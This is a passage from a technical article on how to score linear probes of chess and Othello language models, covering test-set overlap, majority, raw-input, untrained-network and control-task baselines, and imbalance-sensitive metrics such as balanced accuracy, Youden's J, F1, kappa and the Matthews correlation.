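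Splitting by game does not remove positions that different games share. In *Chess-World-Model*, only 5 of 10,000 human test games duplicate a complete training game, yet 22.5% of the test positions also occur in training games. The overlap is 2.3% for games of random moves. It had little effect on that benchmark, where the models still tracked the state of the game with at least 99.9% accuracy on positions they had not seen. A weaker model or probe might lose more accuracy.

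In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) guarded against both kinds of overlap. They removed duplicate games, reserved 50,000 games for testing how well their language models tracked the board, and used only move sequences that never occur in the training data. Their 1,000 test cases lie 51 to 100 turns into a game, so the results provide little information about openings. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) instead leaves common opening positions in both sets to avoid changing the distribution of the test data. Reporting one score for all test positions and another for the unseen ones would keep the natural frequencies and show how much repetition raises the score.

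Bootstrapping by game gives an interval for recall without estimating $\rho$. The researcher draws games from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many games as the original. Each drawn game contributes all its positions, and a game drawn twice counts twice. The researcher then recomputes recall, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two layers, the researcher should score both on the same drawn games each time. The method needs positives from a reasonable number of games. If 50 checks come from six games, the interval will be unreliable because it rests on only six separate pieces of evidence.

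### What 240 positions can resolve

Small curated sets avoid some of these problems but are still short of positives. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* tests a 270-million-parameter chess transformer on Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts annotated 240 positions, 40 for each of six concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre. The researchers trained probes on standard chess and tested them on these positions.

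The paper gives the 40 positives per concept but not the number of negatives. If the other 200 positions served as negatives, always answering "no" would score 83.3%, which is higher than the best score on this test, 76.5%. The training method draws positives and negatives in pairs, which suggests that the test also used equal numbers. The baseline would then be 50%, and 76.5% would be a clear success, but the paper doesn't say whether the test was balanced.

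Even on the favourable reading, with 40 positives and 40 negatives, the set is large enough to detect only large differences. At 75%, accuracy has a standard error of 4.8 points and recall has a standard error of 6.8 points. For one type of probe, accuracy on knight outposts fell from 83.6% on standard chess to 72.4% on Chess960, a drop of a little over two standard errors even if the standard chess figure were exact. Accuracy on centre control fell from 77.2% to 72.9%, which is less than one standard error.

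Accuracy fell for all six concepts with all three types of probe, which is more convincing evidence of a decline than any single drop. However, these 18 comparisons are far from independent because they share the same 240 positions. The paper describes the loss as 10–20%, but the drops in its table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. A different share of negatives in the two test sets could account for part of these drops.

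When the researchers trained and tested on Chess960 alone, they used five-fold cross-validation, which leaves about eight positives per concept in each test fold. At a recall of 75%, the standard error within a fold is 15 points. The paper attributes the erratic layer-by-layer results in this setting to representations that are unstable without memorised openings. Testing on eight positives and training on about 32 could produce similar swings even if the representations were stable.

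## Choosing the baseline a probe must beat

A high probe score is evidence about a network only if a simpler method can't match it on the same test set. Even when a probe beats the majority baseline, its score may come from the move number, information that is easy to read from the input, or memorised labels. Researchers use further baselines to rule out these explanations.

| Baseline | Information it can use | What beating it rules out |
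|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Overall label frequencies | The score comes from one label being common |
| Majority class for each square or move number | Label frequencies within each group | The score comes from knowing the square or the stage of the game |
| Classifier on the raw input | The moves or the board, before the network processes them | The label was already easy to read |
| Probe on an untrained network | The input after it has passed through random weights | The architecture makes the label readable without any training |
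| Probe on random labels | The trained network's activations | The probe has memorised its labels |

The first four baselines in the table tend to get harder to beat from top to bottom, though the order can change. In the Othello studies below, a classifier on the raw input does better than a probe on an untrained network. Random labels check the probe itself, and a high score on them is a warning sign.

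### Error reduction

A margin of two points means little over a baseline of 50% and a lot over a baseline of 97%. Error reduction puts the margin on a common scale:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{probe error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

Error reduction is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's error to the baseline's error. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for a probe that only matches the baseline, and negative for a worse one. Suppose a probe for check in chess is 94.25% accurate on a dataset where 5% of positions are check. Always answering "no" has an error of 5% and the probe has an error of 5.75%, so the error reduction is 1 − 5.75/5 = −0.15, meaning the probe makes 15% more mistakes than the constant answer. With balanced classes, the constant answer would have an error of 50%, and the same probe accuracy would give an error reduction of 1 − 5.75/50 = 0.885.

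Against the majority baseline, for a concept that is true less than half the time, the formula becomes

$$\text{error reduction} = TPR - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot FPR$$

False positives therefore lower error reduction more as the concept gets rarer. The probe in the earlier example of player strengths had the same TPR and FPR in both groups, but its error reduction is 64% on the beginners' positions and 4% on the experts'. Like the plain margin, error reduction is only safe for comparing scores at the same base rate.

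*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses a more general version of error reduction. It divides the probe's margin over a baseline, called the floor, by the distance from the floor to a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. When the rules of a game determine the label, the ceiling is 100% and the measure equals error reduction. A player's rating can't be recovered exactly from the moves of one game, so its ceiling is lower, and plain error reduction understates how much of the available information a probe recovers.

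### Label frequencies and raw input in Othello

Othello shows how far apart the baselines can be. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from the list of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They then trained probes to label each square as black, white or empty.

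The most common label is "empty". The board starts with four discs and each move adds one, so over a full game of 60 moves an average of about 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or 47%. Li and colleagues state that always answering "empty" has a 47% error rate, which would mean 53% accuracy. The count suggests that they swapped the two figures, and Garg puts chance accuracy at 46%. The swap matters little to their argument, but it changes the error reduction. Their best linear probe has an error of 20.4%, which is a 57% reduction from a baseline error of 47% and a 62% reduction from 53%.

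Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, include a baseline that uses the square and the move number. They found the most common label for each square after each move in 60,000 training games, and always answering with that label was 61.8% accurate. This is about 15 points better than always answering "empty", even though the baseline uses no information about which moves were played.

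For a rare yes/no concept, the same baseline can look useless when it isn't. In the invented audit of check, the base rate rose from 1% in the opening to 10% in the late game. "No" is still the majority answer in every phase, so predicting each phase's majority answer gives the same 95% accuracy as always predicting "no". Yet ranking positions by the three phases alone gives an AUROC of 0.70. To detect this, a researcher can fit a classifier on the move number alone and score it with the same metric as the probe, preferably one that doesn't depend on a threshold.

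A classifier trained on the raw input is a stricter baseline. Garg gave his classifiers summaries of the moves, including which player placed each disc. The classifiers did not use the network or simulate flips, the main rule of the game. They labelled 80% of squares correctly. The linear probe for black, white and empty reached only 74%, so it made 30% more errors, an error reduction of −0.30.

A baseline's score depends heavily on what its classifier may compute. A program that applies the rules of Othello to the moves would score 100%, and no probe could beat it. Garg therefore recommends choosing the restricted input before looking at the probe's scores, and reporting several baselines of increasing strength where no single choice is obvious. A simple baseline is the same type of linear probe fitted to the raw input. Beating this baseline shows that the network has made the label easier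 to read.

He found the same problem in language-model probes that classify statements as true or false. On two datasets of number comparisons, a classifier that counted only short strings of characters and words reached 97–99%, so a high probe score on those datasets shows very little. Testing on different wording was more informative. After training on the number comparisons, the text classifier scored 49% on statements about Spanish–English translation, while the published probes reached 97%.

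### Othello-GPT against an untrained network

Li and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. The table gives the range of error rates over the network's eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random legal moves | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

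At its best layer, the linear probe was 79.6% accurate, far above the majority baseline, but the linear probe on the untrained network reached 72.4% at the same layer. Training the network therefore removed only about a quarter of the probe's error. With a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, the error at the best layer fell from 26.2% on the untrained network to 1.7% on the trained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

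Nanda and colleagues used the same trained network but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. "Mine" means black on odd moves and white on even ones, so a probe for black and white has to combine whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can do this, but a linear probe cannot because it computes only a single weighted sum.

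The improvement does not come from label frequencies. Relabelling swaps black and white on alternate turns and leaves empty squares unchanged, so the majority baseline stays the same. Garg finds that the raw-input baseline rises only from 80% with the old labels to 81% with the new ones, and that the linear probe recovers 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found the relative representation, even in a single-layer Othello network. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) measured 99.4% accuracy at layer 5 on 1,000 held-out games. The comparison with random weights had correctly shown that training did little to make "black" and "white" linearly readable, but it couldn't show whether a closely related label was. Researchers who get a result like this should try other ways of defining the concept.

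The follow-up's untrained baseline is hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues report 34–37% accuracy for a linear probe on random weights, while the original study reported 71–73%. Their result is close to the 33% expected from picking one of three labels at random, and always predicting "empty" would score higher. Any reasonably fitted probe should learn at least the majority label, so these figures probably don't show what a linear probe can extract from an untrained network. Comparing each fitted baseline with the majority baseline is a quick way to catch such cases.

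### Why random networks score well

A network with random weights scrambles its input but preserves most of it. As Li and colleagues point out, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, and an untrained network can pass on some information about which moves occurred. It assigns each move a random vector, and its layers mix these vectors. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a linear probe can still detect most of the vectors in the mixture.

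A rough calculation suggests that detecting empty squares accounts for nearly all of the untrained networks' score. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be right on the 47% of squares that are empty and on about half of the rest, which comes to 73%. The untrained networks scored 71–73%. In the follow-up, the linear probe for black and white on the trained network scored about 75%, so it too may have done little more than tell empty squares from occupied ones.

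Chess-GPT, the chess network that Karvonen trained, shows the same pattern with 13 labels per square. Karvonen found that the best probes on random networks labelled about 75% of squares correctly, compared with 99.1% for the trained eight-layer network and 99.6% for the 16-layer one. Probes on the trained networks therefore make 96% and 98% fewer errors than those on random networks, so they easily beat this baseline. He fitted a separate probe for each square, so even a probe on random activations can learn which pieces usually stand there.

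His score for each piece needs its own baseline. Probes on the untrained eight-layer network had an F1 of 0.82 for blank squares and 0.48 for the opponent's bishops, so blank squares had much less room to improve. Training the network closed 96% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect F1 for blank squares, and 97% for bishops.

An untrained network is also a useful baseline when the target is a number, since numbers can be unevenly distributed too. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating. Its average error was 150 points, and a probe on a random network was off by only 215, because most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900 and a guess near the middle was usually close. He then removed the middle of the range and trained the probe to separate players below 1550 from those above 2050. Its accuracy was 90.5% on the 16-layer network and 69.3% on the random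 counterpart. On random networks, these skill probes became more accurate in deeper layers, which he could not explain, so it is safest to compare trained and random networks at the same layer.

On imbalanced data, a probe on an untrained network may score no higher than the majority baseline. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested three probing methods on the language model GPT-2. For the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the majority baseline was 78.33%, and all three methods scored exactly that on a GPT-2 with random weights. As in the earlier idealised example, the activations may still have contained some information that accuracy could not reveal.

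### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many adjustable weights can learn a task by memorising which label goes with which input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much of this a probe can do. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as a type of noun or verb. They build the control task in three steps:

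1. Assign each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and test it on new sentences.

The control task's random tags have no linguistic pattern, so the probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

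Selectivity distinguished probes that had nearly the same accuracy on real tags. On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on control tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real tags and 92.8% on control tags, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, a common way to limit a probe, randomly switches off some of its inputs or hidden units during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

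Most chess positions after the opening occur only once, so chess has no direct equivalent of a recurring word. If each position had its own random label, a probe could memorise the training set but could not predict labels for new positions. A useful control task must attach random labels to something that recurs, such as the king's square or the move number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models by giving all activations from the same step in a chain of reasoning one random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the step. A second control shuffles the real labels within each step to test whether the probe distinguishes activations from the same step.

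Shuffling labels across the whole dataset is simpler and works as a significance test. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reshuffled its labels 999 times for each comparison and refitted the probe each time. The shuffled probes had an average AUROC of 0.50 and a maximum of 0.61, and every real score was higher than all of its shuffled ones. This makes chance an unlikely explanation and shows that the probes were not flexible enough to fit any set of labels. The test doesn't rule out the move number or any other shortcut, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the shortcut.

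### How imbalance enters selectivity

The label proportions of the control task can change selectivity a great deal. Take a yes/no concept with a base rate π below 50%, and suppose that the probe cannot memorise the control labels. Its best strategy on the control task is then to give the commoner label every time. If a share $c$ of the control labels is "yes", control accuracy is the larger of $c$ and $1-c$, so

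$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy} - \max(c,\ 1-c)$$

If the control labels keep the natural proportions, $c$ equals π, and selectivity is the margin over the majority baseline. If a researcher instead draws them 50/50, control accuracy is 50%. A probe that always answers "no" then gets a selectivity of $(1-\pi) - 0.5$, which is 45 points at a base rate of 5%. The table applies both choices to the invented check probe.

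| | Accuracy | Selectivity, 5% "yes" controls | Selectivity, 50% "yes" controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 95.0% | 0.0 points | 45.0 points |
| Check probe | 95.2% | 0.2 points | 45.2 points |

The 45 points come entirely from the difference in label proportions, but a reader who knows the linear probe's 26.0 points on ELMo could easily mistake them for an excellent result.

Hewitt and Liang avoid most of this problem by drawing control tags from the natural distribution of tags. They mention this choice in a footnote, where they say the exact distribution is not crucial. That claim is reasonable for 45 tags, none of which dominates, but wrong for a concept that is true in 5% of positions.

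For networks trained on three synthetic tasks, *Refit the Probe* (2026) built controls by shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves how often each label occurs at each position. Always guessing the most common label for the position scored 50.0%, 24.2% and 17.7%. The average control accuracies were within about 0.2 points of these values, so the controls in effect measured the majority baseline for each position.

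Even a modest mismatch in label proportions between the real and control tasks affects selectivity. In the part-of-speech experiments of Li, Cotterell and Sachan, the most common tag accounts for 12.58% of the real labels but only 6.58% of the control labels. Always predicting that tag would therefore give a selectivity of 6.0 points. Their prompting method has a selectivity of 5.5 points on the untrained GPT-2, which is no better than always predicting the most common tag.

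Matching the proportions removes the spurious points, but control accuracy still has a narrow range when positives are rare. If the probe can memorise the control labels for a share $m$ of the test examples and answers "no" on the rest, its control accuracy is $1-\pi+m\pi$. At a base rate of 5%, only five points separate a probe that memorises none of the control labels (95%) from one that memorises all of them (100%). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids both problems by defining selectivity as a difference in AUROC, because an uninformative probe has an AUROC of 0.5 for any label mix. In its within-step control, selectivity was positive for all 50 main probes and averaged 0.28 for one language model and 0.26 for the other.

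### Does control accuracy measure the probe?

The case for selectivity assumes that control accuracy reflects what the probe can learn by itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan found evidence against this. Their prompting method trains a short sequence of vectors to put before the input, and GPT-2 then outputs the answer directly. They compared it with two ordinary probes on real and control tags, using both a trained and an untrained GPT-2.

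| Method | Real tags, trained | Control tags, trained | Real tags, untrained | Control tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

On the trained network, prompting has the lowest selectivity, 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe, so it seems to learn the most by itself. But on the untrained network it learns almost nothing, which suggests the opposite. Control accuracy also fell for every method when the researchers replaced the trained network with the untrained one, so it probably doesn't depend only on the method.

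Hewitt and Liang note that a probe has to identify a word from the activations before it can match it to its random tag, and that some layers make this easier than others. With the same linear probe, real-tag accuracy was 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, while selectivity was 26.0 and 31.4 points, respectively. They suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to word identity. If so, control accuracy depends on both the probe and the layer. It still shows how much a probe could gain by looking words up, but it can't rank methods by how much they learn unaided, especially when one uses the whole network and the others only read its activations.

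*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative that doesn't depend on tuning the probe for selectivity. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe or learn the probe. Memorising labels takes many bits because it requires a complicated probe or many examples. The baseline still depends on the base rate. Without the activations, a yes/no label takes 1 bit when the classes are balanced but only 0.29 bits at a base rate of 5%, so a probe for a rare concept must beat the lower figure.

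### Pins against three baselines

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (ICML 2026) combined the three stricter baselines in one chess experiment. It tests whether a linear probe can detect absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess without searching ahead. In an absolute pin, a piece can't legally move because it would expose its own king to attack. The study compares the probe with one on the bitboard, which lists every piece and square as ones and zeros, and with untrained-network and random-label baselines.

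A linear probe on the bitboard is a strong baseline for concepts like material count, which a weighted sum over single pieces can compute exactly. It is a weak baseline for pins, because a pin depends on a king, a pinned piece and an attacker standing on one line with nothing else between them. The probe can learn little more than that pins are more likely when queens are still on the board. If a probe on the network beats this baseline, that is evidence that the network has combined the positions of several pieces.

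The study's abstract reports that the probe scored "well above" all three baselines but doesn't give the scores or the base rate of pins. If the metric is accuracy, the probe can beat the majority baseline by a wide margin only when pins are fairly common in the test set.

The study also changed the network's activations along the probe's pin direction, which altered the network's evaluation of positions but rarely the move it recommended. Changes of the same size along a control direction, for the broader concept of a king in line with an enemy rook, bishop or queen, had a larger effect. Every absolute pin includes such an alignment, so a probe that detected only alignments would still find every pin. Its false positives would depend on how many alignments in the test set are not pins. Testing the probe only on positions with an alignment would show whether it can distinguish pins from other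 alignments.

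## Balanced accuracy and other scores from yes/no predictions

A stricter baseline shows what a score is worth on one dataset, but it leaves the base rate inside the score. Balanced accuracy takes it out by giving every class the same weight, however rare it is. For $K$ classes it is the average of their recalls:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the share of class-$k$ examples that the probe labels as $k$. With two classes, balanced accuracy is (TPR + TNR)/2.

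A classifier that always gives the same answer has a recall of 1 for that class and 0 for the other $K-1$ classes, so its balanced accuracy is $1/K$ for any mix of labels. Random guessing has the same balanced accuracy, because a classifier that ignores the activations and answers $k$ with probability $q_k$ has a recall of $q_k$ for class $k$, and these recalls add up to 1. Always answering "empty" in Othello is right for about 47% of squares but has a balanced accuracy of 33.3%. With the 13 labels per square that Karvonen used for chess, a constant answer has a balanced accuracy of 7.7%.

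Papers also use other names for these scores. Baygin and colleagues note that macro-averaged recall is the same as balanced accuracy, whereas micro-averaged F1 is plain accuracy when each example has exactly one label. A high micro F1 for a 13-label piece probe may therefore come mostly from empty squares. If a class never occurs in the test set, its recall is undefined, and the average covers only the remaining classes. This changes the chance level, so researchers should report how many classes were averaged.

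### Youden's J

Youden's J rescales two-class balanced accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1:

$$J = TPR + TNR - 1 = TPR - FPR = 2\cdot\text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

For two classes, the rescaled score $2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$ is also known as informedness. For $K > 2$ classes, the same rescaling subtracts $1/K$ from balanced accuracy and divides the result by $1 - 1/K$.

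*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) explains J using students who copy some of the answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. J equals the share of answers they copied, regardless of what proportion of the correct answers are "yes" or how often the students guess "yes". A probe with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95% has a J of 0.75, so it does as well as a student who copies three quarters of the answers and guesses "yes" on a fifth of the others.

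J also determines how well a probe preserves differences in frequency. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this for "judges", classifiers used to estimate how often a language model shows some behaviour. If the true frequency is $x$, the classifier's estimate is $TPR\cdot x + FPR\cdot(1-x)$, so a true difference of $\Delta x$ between two datasets appears as $J\cdot\Delta x$. Suppose a chess concept holds in 20% of beginners' positions and 5% of experts'. The probe with a J of 0.75 would give estimates of 20% and 8.75%, which shrinks the gap from 15 percentage points to 11.25.

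### F1, macro F1, kappa and the Matthews correlation

The other common scores all change with the base rate, even when TPR and TNR stay the same.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2\pi\cdot TPR}{\pi(1+TPR) + (1-\pi)\,FPR}$$

The formula for F1 leaves out true negatives, so the score depends on which class the researcher calls positive. It falls as positives get rarer, because false positives come to outnumber true positives. Always answering "no" gives an F1 of 0, but always answering "yes" gives $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, as Ferrer (2022) shows in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*. The latter score is 0.10 at a base rate of 5% and 0.67 at 50%, so an F1 of 0.6 is well above what always answering "yes" gives at 5%, but below it at 50%.

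**Macro F1** treats each class as the positive one in turn and averages the two F1 scores:

$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} + \frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}\right)$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so it doesn't depend on which class is called positive, but the base rate still affects both scores. Always answering "no" gets a macro-F1 of 0.33 when the classes are balanced, and this rises towards 0.50 as the share of positives approaches zero.

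**Cohen's kappa** compares accuracy with the agreement that chance would produce if the probe gave the same number of "yes" answers at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \pi\beta + (1-\pi)(1-\beta)$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of examples that the probe labels positive. Kappa equals J when the classes are balanced, and for a probe with some false positives it approaches 0 as π approaches 0. Kappa was designed for two human raters, neither of whom is known to be right. Collot and colleagues object that correcting for chance agreement is irrelevant when the true labels are available, as they usually are in chess.

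**The Matthews correlation** (MCC) is the ordinary correlation coefficient between labels and predictions, with both coded as 0 and 1:

$$MCC = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{n^2\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)\,\beta(1-\beta)}} = J\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\beta(1-\beta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples. The second form, which Chicco and colleagues derive, separates J from a factor that depends on the label mix and the probe's predictions. If the labels are more lopsided than the predictions, the factor is below 1 and the Matthews correlation is lower than J. This usually happens when the concept is rare, because false positives increase the number of "yes" predictions.

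Kappa falls faster than the Matthews correlation as labels become more imbalanced. Burduk (2020), in *Classification Performance Metric for Imbalance Data Based on Recall and Selectivity*, tabulates scores for a classifier that correctly labels 70% of each class. Its balanced accuracy is 0.70 at every label ratio. With one minority example for every four majority examples, the Matthews correlation is 0.33 and kappa is 0.30. With one for every hundred, they are 0.09 and 0.03.

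### One probe at two base rates

The table gives all these scores for an invented probe with a TPR of 0.80 and a TNR of 0.95, tested on 10,000 positions. At a base rate of 5%, the probe produces 400 true positives, 100 false negatives, 475 false positives and 9,025 true negatives. At 50%, the counts are 4,000, 1,000, 250 and 4,750. The last column of scores is for always answering "no" at the 5% base rate.

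| Score | π = 0.05 | π = 0.5 | Always "no", π = 0.05 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.943 | 0.875 | 0.950 | Share of these positions labelled correctly |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 | Accuracy if both classes were equally common |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | Distance from guessing |
| Precision | 0.457 | 0.94 | undefined | Share of "yes" answers that are correct |
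| F1 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0 | Success at finding positives without false alarms |
| Macro F1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.49 | The same, averaged over both classes |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 | Agreement beyond chance |
| Matthews correlation | 0.58 | 0.76 | undefined | Correlation between answers and labels |

Accuracy is higher at the lower base rate, but it is below the majority baseline there. Precision, F1, macro F1, kappa and the Matthews correlation are all lower at the lower base rate. Two probes that separate the classes equally well can therefore have a kappa of 0.55 for one concept and 0.75 for another.

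At a base rate of 5%, more than half of the probe's "yes" answers are wrong, and neither balanced accuracy nor J reflects this.

### The threshold

Balanced accuracy is independent of the base rate only if TPR and TNR stay fixed. Both depend on the decision threshold, and the raw score at which a logistic probe's output reaches the usual threshold of 0.5 depends on the base rate of the training data. In the earlier example with two normal distributions and 5% positives, the threshold that maximises accuracy gives a balanced accuracy of 50.3%. Moving the threshold on the raw score from 3.44 to 0.5 raises it to 69.1% without changing the activations or the probe's learned direction.

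A balanced accuracy close to 50% can therefore mean that the concept is absent from the layer, or that the probe almost never predicts "yes". TPR and TNR distinguish the two cases, because a probe that almost never predicts "yes" has a TPR close to 0 and a TNR close to 1.

The dependence on the threshold may also explain an apparent contradiction. Baygin and colleagues sort 22 scores into 11 that change with the base rate and 11 that don't, and put balanced accuracy in the second group. *FILM* (2025), which proposes a new score for imbalanced data, reports that balanced accuracy and all the other common metrics it tests vary with the share of the minority class. Baygin and colleagues hold TPR and TNR fixed, but a classifier trained on a different label mix is likely to have a different threshold, and therefore a different TPR and TNR.

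The remedy is to choose the threshold on validation data:

1. Fit the probe on the training set.
2. Compute its scores on the validation set, which it has not seen.
3. For each candidate threshold, compute TPR + TNR, and keep the threshold with the highest sum.
4. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to the test set.

Collot and colleagues recommend the same criterion and also insist on choosing the threshold with separate labelled data. Choosing the best threshold on the test set would inflate the score by exploiting chance patterns. With 50 positives and 950 negatives, even a probe with purely random scores would average about 54% balanced accuracy this way. When researchers compare layers, each layer needs its own threshold because the scale of the scores can differ between layers.

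If a logistic regression probe outputs accurate probabilities at the training base rate, the best threshold for balanced accuracy is that base rate. At 5% positives, the probe should answer "yes" whenever its output exceeds 0.05, since the activations then make the concept more likely than it was beforehand. Using the base rate avoids a threshold search, which is noisy when the validation set has few positives. Heavily regularised probes often output distorted probabilities, though, so checking the result against a search is worthwhile.

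The best threshold for one score is rarely the best for another. In the two-normals example, F1 is highest with the threshold at a raw score of about 1.45, the Matthews correlation at about 1.25, and balanced accuracy at 0.5. For F1 and the Matthews correlation, the best threshold also changes with the base rate. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) lowered the share of positives from one in a hundred to one in a million. For a moderately good model, the best threshold ranged from 0.55 to 0.99 for F1 and from 0.53 to 0.99 for the Matthews correlation.

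In the same study, the best threshold for balanced accuracy ranged from 0.24 to 0.60, which is harder to explain. In theory, this threshold is the score that positives and negatives are equally likely to get, so it shouldn't depend on how common each class is. AUROC shouldn't change with the base rate either, but it ranged from 0.879 to 0.999 in the same comparison. Either the scores changed or there were too few positives to estimate the threshold reliably.

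### The cost of each kind of error

Balanced accuracy gives a point of TPR the same weight as a point of TNR. Ferrer relates this to expected cost, which assigns a weight to each type of error and averages the total over the dataset. Balanced accuracy weights each error in inverse proportion to the frequency of its class, so at a base rate of 5% a missed positive counts as much as 19 false alarms. For checkmate in the cur.at games, a miss counts as much as roughly 3,000 false alarms, a weighting few researchers would choose deliberately.

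Ferrer's alternative is to state a weight for each type of error, then divide the probe's total weighted error by that of the best constant answer. A result above 1 means the constant answer is better. If both types of error have the same weight, one minus this ratio is the error reduction from the section on baselines. With the weights that balanced accuracy implies, it is J. The two scores are therefore the same calculation with different weights, which is why the probe in the table can have an error reduction of −0.15 and a J of 0.75 on the same 10,000 positions.

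The range of penalties for which the probe beats constant answers can be more informative than either accuracy or balanced accuracy. Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a miss has a penalty of $c$. On the 5% dataset, the total penalty is $100c + 475$ for the probe, $500c$ for always answering "no", and 9,500 for always answering "yes". The probe's total is the lowest of the three when $c$ is between about 1.2 and 90. Accuracy corresponds to $c = 1$, just outside that range, and balanced accuracy to $c = 19$, well inside it.

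A classifier can also have high balanced accuracy but very low precision. One of the cases Chicco and colleagues constructed has 101 positives among 100,001 examples. The classifier finds 100 of the positives and correctly rejects 95% of the negatives, so its J is 0.94. It also produces 5,000 false positives, so only 2% of its "yes" answers are correct. If a chess probe had these results, they would still be strong evidence that the layer contains the concept.

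### Noise from the rare class

Since each class has half the weight, the smaller one dominates the uncertainty. For independent examples, the standard error is

$$SE = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{TPR(1-TPR)}{P} + \frac{TNR(1-TNR)}{N}}$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. For the probe in the table, it is 0.9 percentage points at a base rate of 5% and 0.3 at 50%, with 10,000 positions in both cases. If the test set had 1,000 positions and 50 positives, it would be 2.9 points, and nearly all of that would come from the recall term. Positions from the same game make it larger still, and bootstrapping by game works for balanced accuracy as it does for recall.

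The formula breaks down when there are very few positives. If a probe finds all four checks in a small test set, its estimated recall is 100% and the formula's recall term is zero, which wrongly treats recall as certain. *The balanced accuracy and its posterior distribution* (Brodersen, Ong and colleagues, 2010) replaces the single figure with a probability distribution. *Classifier uncertainty* explains that combining two distributions, one per class, gives the distribution of balanced accuracy. If every value of each rate is equally plausible before the test, recall afterwards follows a Beta(TP + 1, FN + 1) distribution and the true negative rate follows a Beta(TN + 1, FP + 1) distribution. The researcher draws a value from each, averages the two, and repeats this many thousands of times.

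When the probe correctly identifies all four checks, the middle 95% of the distribution for recall runs from 48% to 99.5%. Balanced accuracy then lies between about 71% and 97% if the true negative rate is known to be close to 95%. The simple calculation would have given 97.5% with almost no uncertainty.

### The dispute over the Matthews correlation

Advocates of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) make the best-known case against balanced accuracy. In *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, Chicco and Jurman (2020) argued that MCC is more reliable than F1 or accuracy because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix. They extended the argument to balanced accuracy in their 2021 paper with Tötsch, and in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023) they proposed MCC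 as the standard metric in place of AUROC.

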